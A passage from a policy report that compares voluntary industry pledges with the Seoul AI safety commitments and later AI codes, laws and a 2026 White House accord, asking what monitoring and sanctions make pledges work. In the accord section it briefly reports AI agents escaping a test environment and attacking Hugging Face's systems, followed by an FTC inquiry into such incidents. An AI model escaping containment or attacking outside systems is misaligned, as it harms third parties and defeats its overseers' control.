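They were cautious about this result. In a second model, which compared each firm only with itself over time, the effect of membership was no longer statistically significant. That model has little power to detect an effect because it depends on the few firms that joined or left. Together, the models give good reason to doubt that membership helped, but weaker reason to think it did harm. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly at the start, which would have made them look dirtier in comparison with other firms.

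The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so the association could truthfully claim great progress. But members improved no faster after 1990 than before, while non-members began improving faster. One possible reason is that the programme drew attention to the companies outside it. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports a simpler explanation from Lenox, that the industry was becoming cleaner mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production. Without a comparison group, people might have credited the pledge with the fall in emissions.

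A later study with more firms and a longer period was less favourable to Responsible Care. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013) covered 1,759 firms and their 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to similar plants outside the programme, while average pollution was falling by about 4% a year.

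The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, found the opposite for accidents. Their main estimate in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013) is that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a 69% reduction. Another method, which paired members with similar non-members, gave a much smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Both estimates favour the programme, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

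The difference between pollution and accidents probably comes from who is harmed. An explosion destroys the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while routine emissions mostly harm other people, so a company may welcome advice on preventing explosions and still do little about emissions. The Seoul commitments include both kinds of promise. Protecting model weights from theft mostly benefits the company that owns them, so a pledge may be enough to spread good practice. Holding back a profitable model because it might help someone build a weapon, however, mainly protects people outside the company.

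### What certification changed

In 1992 the Public Interest Research Group, an American campaign group, telephoned 192 facilities in Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, with nine questions about policies that members were supposed to make public. Only 58% responded, and 17% of those answered every question, or about one in ten of the facilities called. The trade association introduced reviews by industry peers in 1996. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, point out that these reviews were not audits and did not look for breaches of regulations. When the campaigners repeated the survey in 1998, only a quarter of facilities were willing and able to provide the required information.

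In 2002 the association approved a stricter system. From 2005 members had to hire an independent certifier, complete a first round of certification by the end of 2007, and renew it every three years. This should have been a good test of whether outside checks can make a weak pledge effective, since the same companies were in the programme before and after the change.

Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna's *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) found no statistically discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010. A 2013 draft had reported that members began to pollute less than non-members once certification started, and other scholars cited the draft as evidence for outside monitoring. Li and colleagues found no significant effect on accidents in a sample of 1,460 facilities.

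Finding no discernible effect does not prove that certification did nothing, and companies may have had little room left to reduce accidents. But certifiers checked whether a company had the right management practices, and a company with excellent procedures for setting targets can still set easy ones. Similarly, an auditor might confirm that an AI company has a safety framework, a responsible executive and a schedule of reviews without learning whether its models are dangerous or its thresholds are too lax.

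### The UN Global Compact: a strict rule about paperwork

The United Nations launched the Global Compact in 2000. Companies that join promise to support ten principles on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption. A company joins by having its chief executive write a letter of commitment, and must then submit a public report every year, called a Communication on Progress.

The UN Global Compact has a permanent office, a reporting template and fixed dates, all of which the Seoul commitments lack. Its *Communication on Progress 2026 Step-by-Step Submission Guide* (2026) gives companies from 1 April to 31 July to report. The office marks those that miss the deadline as "non-communicating" on its website, and removes them on 1 January 2027 if they still have not reported. Companies can answer a standard questionnaire or upload their own sustainability report instead, which makes the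 reports harder to compare.

The office began removing companies in January 2008, starting with 394, according to CSRwire. By mid-2026, the UN Global Compact's *Delisted Participants* gave a total of 20,671. That total includes non-business organisations and removals for every reason, so it overstates the number of companies removed for failing to report.

Being marked as a non-reporter can cost a company money. *The Penalization of Non-Communicating UN Global Compact's Companies by Investors* found that after the office listed a company as non-communicating, its shares lost an average of 1.6% over five trading days, beyond what market movements would predict. For a company worth $10 billion, that would be $160 million, far more than the cost of filling in a questionnaire.

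But a company can satisfy the rule whether it reports bad conduct or leaves it out. The UN Global Compact's *Integrity Measures Policy* says the initiative has neither "the mandate or resources, to monitor or measure participants' performance". The office can remove a company for serious abuses only as a last resort, generally after the company has admitted them or a court has found it guilty. While a complaint is open, everyone involved is supposed to avoid public statements about it. The Compact's founders defended this approach because they wanted companies with serious problems to join, learn from others and improve, which a threat of expulsion might have discouraged.

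Berliner and Prakash (2014), in *“Bluewashing” the Firm?*, tested whether that happened. They followed 2,950 American companies from 2000 to 2010, using ratings that investors buy to judge companies' social and environmental conduct. The ratings list "strengths", such as having a recycling programme or a human rights policy, and "concerns", such as hazardous waste, heavy emissions or a labour scandal in the supply chain. Berliner and Prakash treated strengths as cheap to acquire and concerns as expensive to remove. Earlier research supports this for the environmental ratings, where concerns were associated with actual pollution and strengths were not.

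One study tracked how each company's ratings changed after it joined, and compared this with the change in non-members' ratings over the same years. Relative to non-members, members' strengths rose by about 1.5 standard deviations and their concerns by about 0.7. Companies that joined added policies and programmes, but their record on more serious matters got worse relative to other companies.

Only 42 of the 2,950 companies were members, so a few large firms could have influenced the result. Analysts may also look harder at a company that has just made a public promise, and find more to criticise. Berliner and Prakash tried to correct for this and for the fact that companies with worse records were more likely to join. Concerns still rose in their main alternative models, but in one of them the gain in strengths was smaller and no longer statistically significant. The evidence that membership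 failed to fix serious problems is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular estimate of the damage.

The Compact suggests that a secretariat and a reporting template would make it easy to see which companies had not reported on their Seoul commitments, and investors might punish those companies. But these measures alone would not show whether the reports were true or whether the companies had become safer.

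### INPO: inspections with a regulator behind them

In March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) the same year to inspect one another's plants and spread good practice. *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies* describes how the industry, which funds INPO, borrowed from the nuclear navy. INPO's first chief executive was Eugene Wilkinson, a retired admiral. INPO works with ordinary staff and managers as well as executives.

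INPO's inspection teams include experienced staff from other companies. Each plant receives a numerical grade, and the company's chief executive hears the criticism in person. In a closed session at an annual conference, the chief executives see the plants ranked from best to worst, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*. An executive who told Claims Journal (2010) that the industry would "sink or swim together" also said, "When the CEO of INPO calls you, you call him back immediately."

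INPO's pressure on companies goes beyond embarrassment. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports that in its first 15 years INPO persuaded some companies to shut plants or delay starting them until they had fixed particular problems. INPO's grades also affect what a reactor's owner pays to the industry's collective insurer. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, listed insurance rates among the sources of its authority, along with tough language, follow-up and confidentiality.

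INPO works confidentially, whereas most proposals for monitoring AI rely on the public to judge companies. Plant managers can admit mistakes to INPO more freely if they don't expect those mistakes to become public. But the public then has to trust that the industry is dealing with bad plants, and INPO's board consists entirely of nuclear executives.

That trust would be harder to justify without the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government agency that licenses reactors. King and Lenox report that INPO twice chose to show the NRC its assessment of a plant. The NRC could then inspect the plant itself, and in one case it ordered a shutdown. Joseph Rees, a political scientist who studied INPO, called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Companies knew that if they ignored their peers, INPO could call in the NRC, which had the power to close their plants.

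In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Rees credits INPO with surprising success in raising safety standards. The title refers to operators' belief that a serious accident at any plant could bring down the whole industry. Wolak and Taylor, who compared the regulation of risk in nuclear power and finance, also credit INPO with comprehensive monitoring and strong incentives to reduce risk.

Neither account provides a test like the one King and Lenox applied to chemicals, because INPO covers the whole American nuclear industry, so there are no non-members to compare. The NRC also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, and operators gained experience as their reactors aged. INPO probably helped, since it persuaded some plants to shut, but nobody can say how much of the improvement it caused.

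### The Bangladesh Accord: a voluntary contract

On 24 April 2013, the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them workers making clothes for foreign brands. Many brands already had voluntary codes of conduct, and private auditors had visited factories in the building. Within weeks, brands and two global union federations signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. Joining was voluntary, but the Accord's terms were legally binding on the brands that signed, which eventually numbered more than 200.

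Independent engineers inspected about 1,600 factories for structural, electrical and fire hazards. The Accord published each factory's inspection report and repair plan, so workers and journalists could follow progress. Brands had to help make the repairs affordable, and had to stop buying from any factory that refused to carry them out. Because the ban applied to all signatories, a factory owner could not avoid it by supplying a different signatory.

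The unions could also take a dispute with a brand first to a committee with equal numbers of brand and union representatives and then, if necessary, to binding arbitration that courts could enforce. In 2016 the unions brought cases against two brands, accusing them of failing to get repairs done on time. Both settled before a tribunal gave a final ruling on the repairs, and one agreed in January 2018 to pay $2.3 million, mostly for repairs at more than 150 factories.

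By the time the first agreement expired in 2018, factories had repaired more than 80% of the hazards from the initial inspections, according to the Accord's own figures. Repairing a fire exit directly improves safety, unlike adopting a new company policy. The figures don't show what would have happened without the Accord, since the Bangladeshi government and foreign donors were also working on factory safety after the disaster.

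A rival programme complicates the case for arbitration. Walmart, Gap and other North American retailers objected to the legal liability in the Accord and formed the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety. It also inspected factories, published results and cut off suppliers that refused repairs, but it gave unions no comparable power to take brands to arbitration. The Alliance reported that its factories had completed more than 90% of their repairs by the end of 2018. The two programmes covered different factories and each reported its own results, so the figures don't show which was better. They do suggest that inspections and the threat of losing customers led to many of the repairs.

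The split is also relevant to whether a stricter text would have lost signatories at Seoul. Some of the largest retailers stayed out of the Accord, but they created a second monitored programme with terms they preferred, because returning to unmonitored promises after Rana Plaza would have been hard to defend.

### The EU disinformation code: from free-form reports to legal duties

In October 2018 Facebook, Google, Twitter and Mozilla signed a voluntary code of practice on disinformation with the European Commission's support. Their promises included removing fake accounts, making political advertising more transparent and helping researchers. The code provided for reports from the companies but set no common measurements or penalties.

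The Commission asked for monthly reports before the European elections of May 2019, then reviewed the code's first year. In its September 2020 assessment, it credited the code with creating a way to hold the platforms to account, but found that they had applied it inconsistently. Companies used different definitions and had no agreed indicators of success. Many of their figures covered the world or the whole EU, so a national regulator could not tell what had happened in its own country.

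A stronger code followed in June 2022, with 34 signatories, 44 commitments and 128 specific measures. It introduced a common reporting template, a public website for the reports, a permanent task force and figures for individual countries. When the first full set of reports appeared in early 2023, the Commission publicly criticised Twitter's for a lack of data, which the common template made easy to see by comparison with the others.

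Twitter left the EU's disinformation code in May 2023. Under the 2018 arrangements it might have escaped further scrutiny, but by then the EU had passed the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks to society whether or not they sign anything. The Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the Act. In February 2025 the Commission endorsed the code as an official code of conduct under the Act, effective from July. Large platforms that sign must now pay for independent audits of whether they keep their commitments.

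Signing remains voluntary, and companies can still choose which commitments to accept. Google told the Commission in January 2025 that it would not add the fact-checking envisaged by the code to its search results or YouTube videos. The prospect of legal consequences may therefore have led companies to promise less, much as the high-cost company in the earlier calculation stayed out once there was a monitor.

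The evidence of success is mainly about reporting. Better templates made the companies' actions more visible, but they don't measure whether Europeans encounter fewer falsehoods as a result. There is no long, consistent record, comparable to the EPA's figures on toxic emissions, of how much disinformation people see on each platform.

### How far the comparison can be trusted

| Pledge | Promise | Monitor | Sanction | Measured result |
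|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care | Follow management codes; companies set their own targets | Self-assessment; peer review from 1996; certifiers from 2005 | Expulsion on paper, unused in the first decade | Pollution fell no faster than at non-members; fewer accidents in the early years; no discernible effect from certification |
| UN Global Compact | Support ten principles and report every year | An office that checks whether reports arrive | Public listing, then removal, for not reporting | More policies and programmes, but a worse record on serious concerns |
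| INPO | Meet high operating standards | Inspections by INPO staff and industry peers | Ranking before peers, insurance costs, referral to the NRC | Some plants shut until repaired; overall effect credited by experts but not isolated |
| Bangladesh Accord | Make supplier factories safe | Independent engineers, with published reports | Loss of all signatory customers for factories; arbitration for brands | More than 80% of initial hazards repaired by 2018 |
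| EU disinformation code | Act against disinformation and report on it | The Commission and a task force; auditors from 2025 | None in 2018; fines under a separate law later | More comparable reports; effect on disinformation unknown |

Companies choose whether to join a pledge, and the ones that join differ from the rest. King and Lenox found that Responsible Care attracted larger, better-known and dirtier firms, so a simple comparison of members and non-members would wrongly attribute to the programme pollution that predated it. The later studies tried to correct for this by using a factor that affects whether a company joins but is assumed to have no other connection with its conduct. Berliner and Prakash, for example, used the number of other companies in the same sector that had joined the Global Compact. That assumption could be wrong if, for instance, a scandal affecting a whole sector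 pushed many companies to join and also changed how they behaved.

The same caution applies to the Seoul commitments. If the three companies that had safety frameworks before signing turn out to have better safety records than companies that never signed, signing may not have contributed to the difference.

The five pledges are also not a random sample. They are famous, long-lasting or well documented, and many weaker pledges probably disappeared before anyone studied them. Their designs differ in several ways. INPO had inspections, financial penalties, a shared fear of disaster and a powerful regulator, so its record cannot show which of these mattered most. The comparison is more useful for ruling out simple claims, such as that a reporting template is enough, than for estimating what any one feature would achieve in AI.

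### Would the same conditions work for frontier AI?

Comparable reports helped the European Commission spot Twitter's missing data and let the Global Compact's office identify companies that had stopped reporting. But the most revealing information about Responsible Care came from a law that applied to members and non-members alike. King and Lenox doubted that anyone could have done a similar study in most other industries. AI has no standard unit of measurement equivalent to a pound of arsenic. Two companies can test for the same danger using different questions, amounts of effort and versions of a model, then publish results that look comparable even though they aren't.

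Dates and names are easier to compare, such as when a company finished its tests, when the public could first use the model, and which outsiders tested it and for how long. Those details would have settled much of the argument about Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

**Outside inspection** worked best where inspectors examined the hazard directly. The Accord's engineers examined columns and fire doors, and INPO's teams watched people operate reactors. Responsible Care's certifiers checked management practices, and researchers could not detect a benefit. An AI inspector could check some things almost as directly, such as whether a company protects its model weights as it promised or ran a required test before release. Determining whether a model has a dangerous capability is much harder, because a tester who doesn't find one may have looked in the wrong way. AI evaluators are also still developing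 their standards, while the engineers in Bangladesh could use existing building standards.

A credible penalty has to apply to the conduct that matters and be worse for the company than complying. The Global Compact penalises companies for missing paperwork, so they can avoid the penalty just by filing it. A Bangladeshi factory that refused repairs could lose every customer on the Accord's list, which was much worse than paying for the repairs. The Seoul signatories share no such customers or insurer. Removing a company from a British government web page would cause some embarrassment, but hardly enough to outweigh the revenue from a leading model. Large buyers could create a stronger penalty by refusing to use models from companies that break their promises, though they would have to give up a product they want.

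**Shared exposure** to one company's accident did not make Responsible Care's members cut pollution faster, even though the public had not distinguished between chemical companies after Bhopal. King and Lenox suggest that the companies were protecting a common reputation, which a trade association can improve through public relations as well as through cleaner factories. Shared exposure is also the condition on which AI looks most promising at first, because there are only a few companies at the frontier and the public may not distinguish between them after a disaster.

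Competition weakens the incentive further. Suppose a company can reduce the chance of a rival's accident by an amount *d* if it spends *k* on pressing that rival to be careful. An accident would cost the company *S* in lost public trust, but would also bring it customers worth *g* from the rival. Pressing the rival is worthwhile only if:

*d × (S − g) > k*

As an invented example, suppose *d* is 0.1, *S* is 50 and *k* is 2. A nuclear operator whose customers can't switch suppliers has a *g* of zero, so it gains 5, which is more than *k*. An AI company that expects to win customers worth 40 gains only 1, which is less than *k*, so it does better to keep quiet. This may be one reason signatories have rarely criticised each other. The calculation changes if the accident is bad enough to stop people using AI from any company, because then *S* is very large and there are few customers to win.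 After Three Mile Island, nuclear operators believed an accident could do this to their industry. AI companies might come to believe the same about theirs, but their public reasons for weakening safety promises have so far been about keeping up with rivals.

INPO and the later disinformation code got much of their force from regulators. Companies that ignored INPO risked scrutiny from the NRC, and Twitter could leave the code but would still be bound by the Digital Services Act. Bangladesh is a partial exception because the state had failed to enforce its building rules, so the Accord relied on contracts, arbitration and the brands' buying power. A pledge therefore needs an outside authority whose decisions companies can't ignore, though it doesn't have to be a government agency with expertise in the industry.

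The Seoul hosts had no equivalent in May 2024. Britain's AI Safety Institute had no power to delay a release, and South Korea had not yet passed its own AI law. If a group of AI companies had set up their own version of INPO that summer and found a signatory breaking its promises, they could have told a government, but in most of the signatories' home countries no official would have had clear authority to act on the warning.

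## What happened when later AI pledges and laws added oversight?

Governments have since written AI pledges and laws with some of the oversight that the Seoul commitments lacked. The OECD runs a reporting template for one voluntary code. The European Commission can fine companies under the law behind a second, European code, and several American states have begun to require disclosures or audits. Nine of the twenty Seoul signatories accepted the European code's safety chapter, and only Meta is known to have refused the code outright. Six of the twenty signed a new pledge at the White House in September 2026, but it also had no monitor or penalties.

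### The Hiroshima code: one questionnaire for everybody

In October 2023 the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, published a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI as part of its Hiroshima AI Process. The code lists eleven actions, such as testing models before release, reporting their limits and protecting them from theft. In the same document, the G7 governments promised to work with the OECD on ways of monitoring whether organisations followed the code. Britain, a G7 member that co-hosted the Seoul summit nearly seven months later, had therefore already agreed in principle that a voluntary AI code needed monitoring.

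The OECD tested a questionnaire with volunteers in the summer of 2024 and launched the final version in February 2025. Its seven sections cover topics such as identifying risks, securing models, labelling AI-generated content and funding safety research. The OECD publishes each organisation's answers online. At the launch, thirteen companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, promised to take part. The first round produced twenty reports, many from Japanese firms such as NTT and NEC, and none from Meta or xAI.

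Because every company answers the same questions, readers can compare how two companies say they handle incidents, which the Seoul text did not make possible. Most of the answers are free text, though, so one company may describe a procedure in detail while another refers to a policy published elsewhere. In September 2025, the OECD analysed the first twenty reports and identified which practices were common and which were still rare. For example, tools for labelling AI-generated content were at an early stage outside the largest firms. The OECD did not rank the companies or test whether their answers were true.

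The questionnaire carries no penalty for misleading answers or for not answering. It is therefore somewhat weaker than the UN Global Compact, whose office at least removes companies that stop reporting.

About fifteen months passed between the G7's promise and a working questionnaire. Britain and South Korea could hardly have had one ready by May 2024, but they could have put the same promise in the Seoul text. Perhaps officials left it out because they expected the OECD's work to cover the gap. That would be a sensible reason, but nobody involved has given it, and the questionnaire follows the Hiroshima code rather than the Seoul commitments.

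### The EU code: voluntary to sign, with a law behind it

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has placed duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models in Europe. For the most capable models, a company must assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Companies can show that they meet these duties by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which resembles the Seoul commitments.

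As at Seoul, each company writes its own safety framework, but the code requires it to give the framework to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Before a new model goes on sale, the company must also send the office a report explaining which tests it ran and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. It must bring in independent evaluators unless it can show that the model is as safe as one already assessed or that it could not find anyone qualified. The company must also report serious incidents by set deadlines, the shortest of which is two days for a major disruption of critical infrastructure.

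Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter post *The Week in AI Governance* lists Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere among the companies that committed to signing, with Microsoft likely to follow. The Commission's first list, in August 2025, also included Amazon, IBM and Microsoft. Counting xAI, which signed only the safety chapter, nine of the twenty Seoul signatories signed.

xAI accepted the code's chapter with the most intrusive oversight but rejected the other two, complaining of overreach, especially on copyright. The Seoul text does not mention copyright. Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, objected that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. Neither company said that it could not accept a monitor for severe risks. Mowshowitz thought the press had missed the significance of every important developer except Meta accepting a safety text with an enforcement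 mechanism. He expected that even Anthropic would have to do more than before.

But these signatures do not prove that the same companies would have accepted the same terms at Seoul. The AI Act applies to a company whether or not it signs the code, and a company that doesn't sign has to prove its compliance some other way and can expect more questions. In the earlier calculation, staying out of a pledge cost nothing. The high-cost company stayed out because it would have lost 5 by signing a monitored pledge and keeping its word (a benefit of 15 against a cost of 20). Suppose staying out now costs it 8 in legal work and extra inquiries. The pledge is no more attractive than before, but the company signs because losing 5 is better than losing 8. It then keeps its promise because breaking it would cost 30 on average.

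Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents from the companies, test their models itself or appoint experts to do so, and require access to the models for testing. The Commission can now order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for refusing access or supplying misleading information. Companies with models already on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The powers are too new to have much of a record, and nobody outside the Commission knows how readily it would use them against a large American company.

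All of this also applies to Meta, which refused to sign the code. It avoided the code's particular procedures, but the AI Office still oversees it. Seoul was very different, because a company that didn't sign had made no commitments.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closest to turning the Seoul commitments into law. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. If they change it significantly, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. Companies at Seoul also promised public updates with reasons, but set no deadline. The California law also specifies who receives safety information, which the Seoul text left undefined. Developers must report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days, and regularly send the office summaries of their assessments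 of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including when a company breaks its own framework or makes a false statement about following it. The attorney general can therefore now take a dispute like the one over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex to court, though only after the release. The strictest duties apply to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, so one violation would cost them at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. A public lawsuit would hurt most of these companies more than the penalty.

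New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them and publish annual reports. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Neither state's law includes a routine outside audit, but Illinois's SB 315 requires one every year from 2028. California passed a law on standards for such audits in September 2026, the first state to do so according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?*

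In August 2024, three months after Seoul, OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, an earlier California bill that would have required annual outside audits from 2026. The governor vetoed it. The companies' public objections were mostly about legal liability, the effect on innovation and the case for federal rather than state rules, so their opposition is weak evidence that they found audits in particular unacceptable.

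The state laws may not last in their current form. The Trump administration wants a national framework that overrides them, according to Mondaq's *The FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement Concerning The Suppression Of Accuracy* (2026), but Congress has not yet agreed on one.

### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". In July, OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had since called for the industry to slow down. All six companies had already signed the Seoul commitments.

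Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of the single page. It says each company should have four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, covering cyber, biological and chemical threats, and that stop models from hacking into other systems;
- an internal team that makes sure these controls work and that the company fixes any problems;
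- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work as intended;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

The accord goes further on verification than the Seoul commitments, under which a company could comply by explaining that no outsiders took part. It is weaker on most other points. It does not require companies to publish a safety framework or set a threshold at which they would stop, and it sets no deadline. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* adds that the signatories did not specify who qualifies as an auditor, what methods the auditor should use, or whether anyone outside the company will see the results. No federal agency supervises the arrangement.

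The company would choose and pay its own auditor. Avani Desai, whose firm Schellman sells assessments of this kind, asks who audits the auditors (Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*). The question is fair, though she has a commercial interest in the answer. Even a better auditor who checked whether controls were "operating as intended" would be checking them against the company's own intentions. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, similarly objects that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The certifiers in the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme also examined management systems that companies had designed themselves, and researchers found no discernible effect on pollution.

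Trump gave something close to a reason for leaving out a government monitor, which no official has done for Seoul. "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models," he told reporters, because they are so complex (Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). This seems to conflict with the accord's third layer, which depends on outsiders getting into the models. He preferred to rely on the companies, and the next day, according to Head Topics' *Six AI Giants Self-Regulate in White House Agreement Under Trump*, he predicted that they would police one another.

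The companies' public demands do not explain the accord's weakness very well. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a critical blog post, points out that Amodei had asked for outside evaluators working inside the labs and that OpenAI had dropped its opposition to Californian safety bills. It concludes that the 308-word accord contains less than any signatory had publicly demanded. That is probably too sweeping for all six signatories, but it holds for Anthropic and OpenAI. No public account of the drafting exists, so the companies may have asked for less in private, or the White House may have refused to go further.

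The same post suggests a different motive, which is that regulation may give the large labs an advantage over smaller competitors. The signatories acknowledge that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". If Congress did so, the large labs would already have the required teams and committees, while smaller competitors would have to build them. The motive is a guess, but the advantage would exist whether or not anyone planned it.

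Even a weak text did not attract every company. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Both companies had signed the Seoul commitments and the much more demanding European code. It isn't clear whether anyone asked them to sign this time.

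### Could a consumer regulator punish a broken promise?

A voluntary promise can have legal consequences even if its text contains none. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londoño (2026) argues that the companies' public promises have given the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) a way to punish them if they break their word. The FTC, the American consumer-protection agency, enforces a law that forbids businesses to deceive their customers. Londoño thinks the joint commitment is in many ways a good step, but is concerned that companies pick their own auditors and that the government's role is unclear.

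The idea predates the accord. When companies made the first White House pledges in 2023, the law firm Kelley Drye's *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t Just Voluntary* compared them to privacy policies. Most American companies were not legally required to promise much in those policies, yet the FTC has brought hundreds of cases against companies whose conduct did not match them. Most of these cases were settled, so courts have tested the theory less often than the number of cases suggests.

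To show deception, the FTC needs a statement, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably and that matters to the consumer's decision. The accord may satisfy the first part because its closing sentence, "each of our companies are committed to doing this", is a claim about the companies themselves, although most of the accord gives opinions about what companies "should" do. The companies also say the four layers will give customers confidence in the technology, so they can't easily argue that the promise had nothing to do with customers.

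A pledge to hire an auditor is hard to enforce without a deadline, because a company can say it is still looking for one. A company that hires a lenient auditor has arguably kept its word. The FTC would also have to show that people chose a product partly because of the promise, which is more plausible for a bank buying software than for someone paying for a chatbot. Even if the agency won, a first case like this usually ends in an order to change behavior, with fines only if the company breaks the order.

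It is also unclear whether the current FTC would want to try. Holland & Knight (2026), another law firm, says the agency acts against false claims about what AI products can do but avoids legal theories that might slow innovation. The policy on deceptive AI that the FTC proposed in July covers companies that secretly distort their models' answers for ideological reasons, not companies that break safety promises. According to AI Central, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has described the labs' safety campaign as an attempt to shut out competitors. Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with harmful uses of AI but, as Duball noticed, not the FTC.

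However, the day after the accord was signed, the FTC disclosed that it had been investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies for weeks. AI Central reports that the inquiry covers how the companies disclosed and contained incidents with their agents, and that the FTC plans to compel executives to testify. The FTC also wants evidence from METR, which examined several of the incidents. An agency with these powers can find out things that journalists and watchdogs can't. But the inquiry began because of the incidents, and there is no sign that it concerns the accord or the Seoul commitments.

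Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC until 2025, does not share Londoño's optimism. ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026) quotes her calling self-regulation by large technology companies "a proven failure", and she wants Congress to act.

If Londoño is right, his argument also applies to the Seoul commitments. Eleven of the twenty signatories are American, and all of them publicly promised to publish a safety framework. A promise to publish a framework by February 2025 is much easier to test than a stated belief that each company should have an auditor. The FTC has not announced a case against any company for breaking the Seoul promise.

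### A test from foreign-investment deals

The Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* finds that the White House accord fails a test used for foreign investment deals. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign investments for national security risks, often lets a deal proceed if the companies accept certain conditions. By law, those conditions must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. Connor Martin, who applied this test to the accord, is a fellow at the think tank and a former deputy director of CFIUS.

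He first objects that a government lawyer would strike "believe" and "should" from a CFIUS agreement because nobody can prove statements with those words false. He reads the companies as saying "will" only about holding regular meetings on safety standards. He does not discuss the closing sentence about being "committed", which is the best material for an FTC case, but he is right that the statement has no date and no measurable content.

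Martin also argues that a company will move staff and computing power from capability to safety only if extra safety work pays at least as well as extra capability work. The accord doesn't make safety work more profitable or neglecting it more expensive. Companies are under severe pressure to spend on capability. Anthropic's leaked filing for its stock-market listing showed an operating loss of $8 billion in 2025, while revenue had grown more than tenfold to $4.6 billion.

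An outside audit would normally raise *p*, the chance in the earlier calculation that a broken promise hurts the company. Under the accord, however, the auditor reports to the company's own board. The directors may learn of a breach without customers, rivals or governments finding out, so *p* may hardly change. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, proposes having auditors report to a federal agency instead (The News International). That change would make the audits useful for monitoring even without a penalty.

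Martin's test is demanding for a voluntary pledge. Companies accept CFIUS conditions because the government can otherwise block a deal they want. Neither the White House in 2026 nor the hosts at Seoul made anything of comparable value depend on signing. Still, the test separates monitoring, verification and enforcement, which people often conflate. The Hiroshima questionnaire, for example, makes companies' claims easier to monitor without verifying or enforcing anything, and a government can choose to do only that.

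Martin and Londoño disagree less than their titles suggest. Martin looks at what the document itself obliges a company to do, which is almost nothing, while Londoño relies on a law that already existed. Whether that law matters depends on an agency whose chairman is sceptical of the companies' safety campaign. The chairman now also belongs to the president's new "Super Intelligence Force", a White House committee. Head Topics says the committee is meant both to manage relations with the companies and to keep America ahead in AI.

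Private lawsuits are another possibility. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) warns that voluntary commitments can shape what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. Someone suing an AI company over an accident could cite the accord and ask why the company had no outside auditor. OpenAI already faces a class action over the Hugging Face attack. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, likewise expects existing law to punish companies that neglect security. Safety advocates reply that such laws apply only after the damage is done.

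The accord was no firmer by early November. Trump had said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety but had not explained what it would do. On 7 November, IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap* still described the US government as dependent on the companies' assurances because it could not yet assess the most advanced systems itself.

### Could Seoul have had more?

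| Instrument | Companies | Monitor | Template | Verification | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
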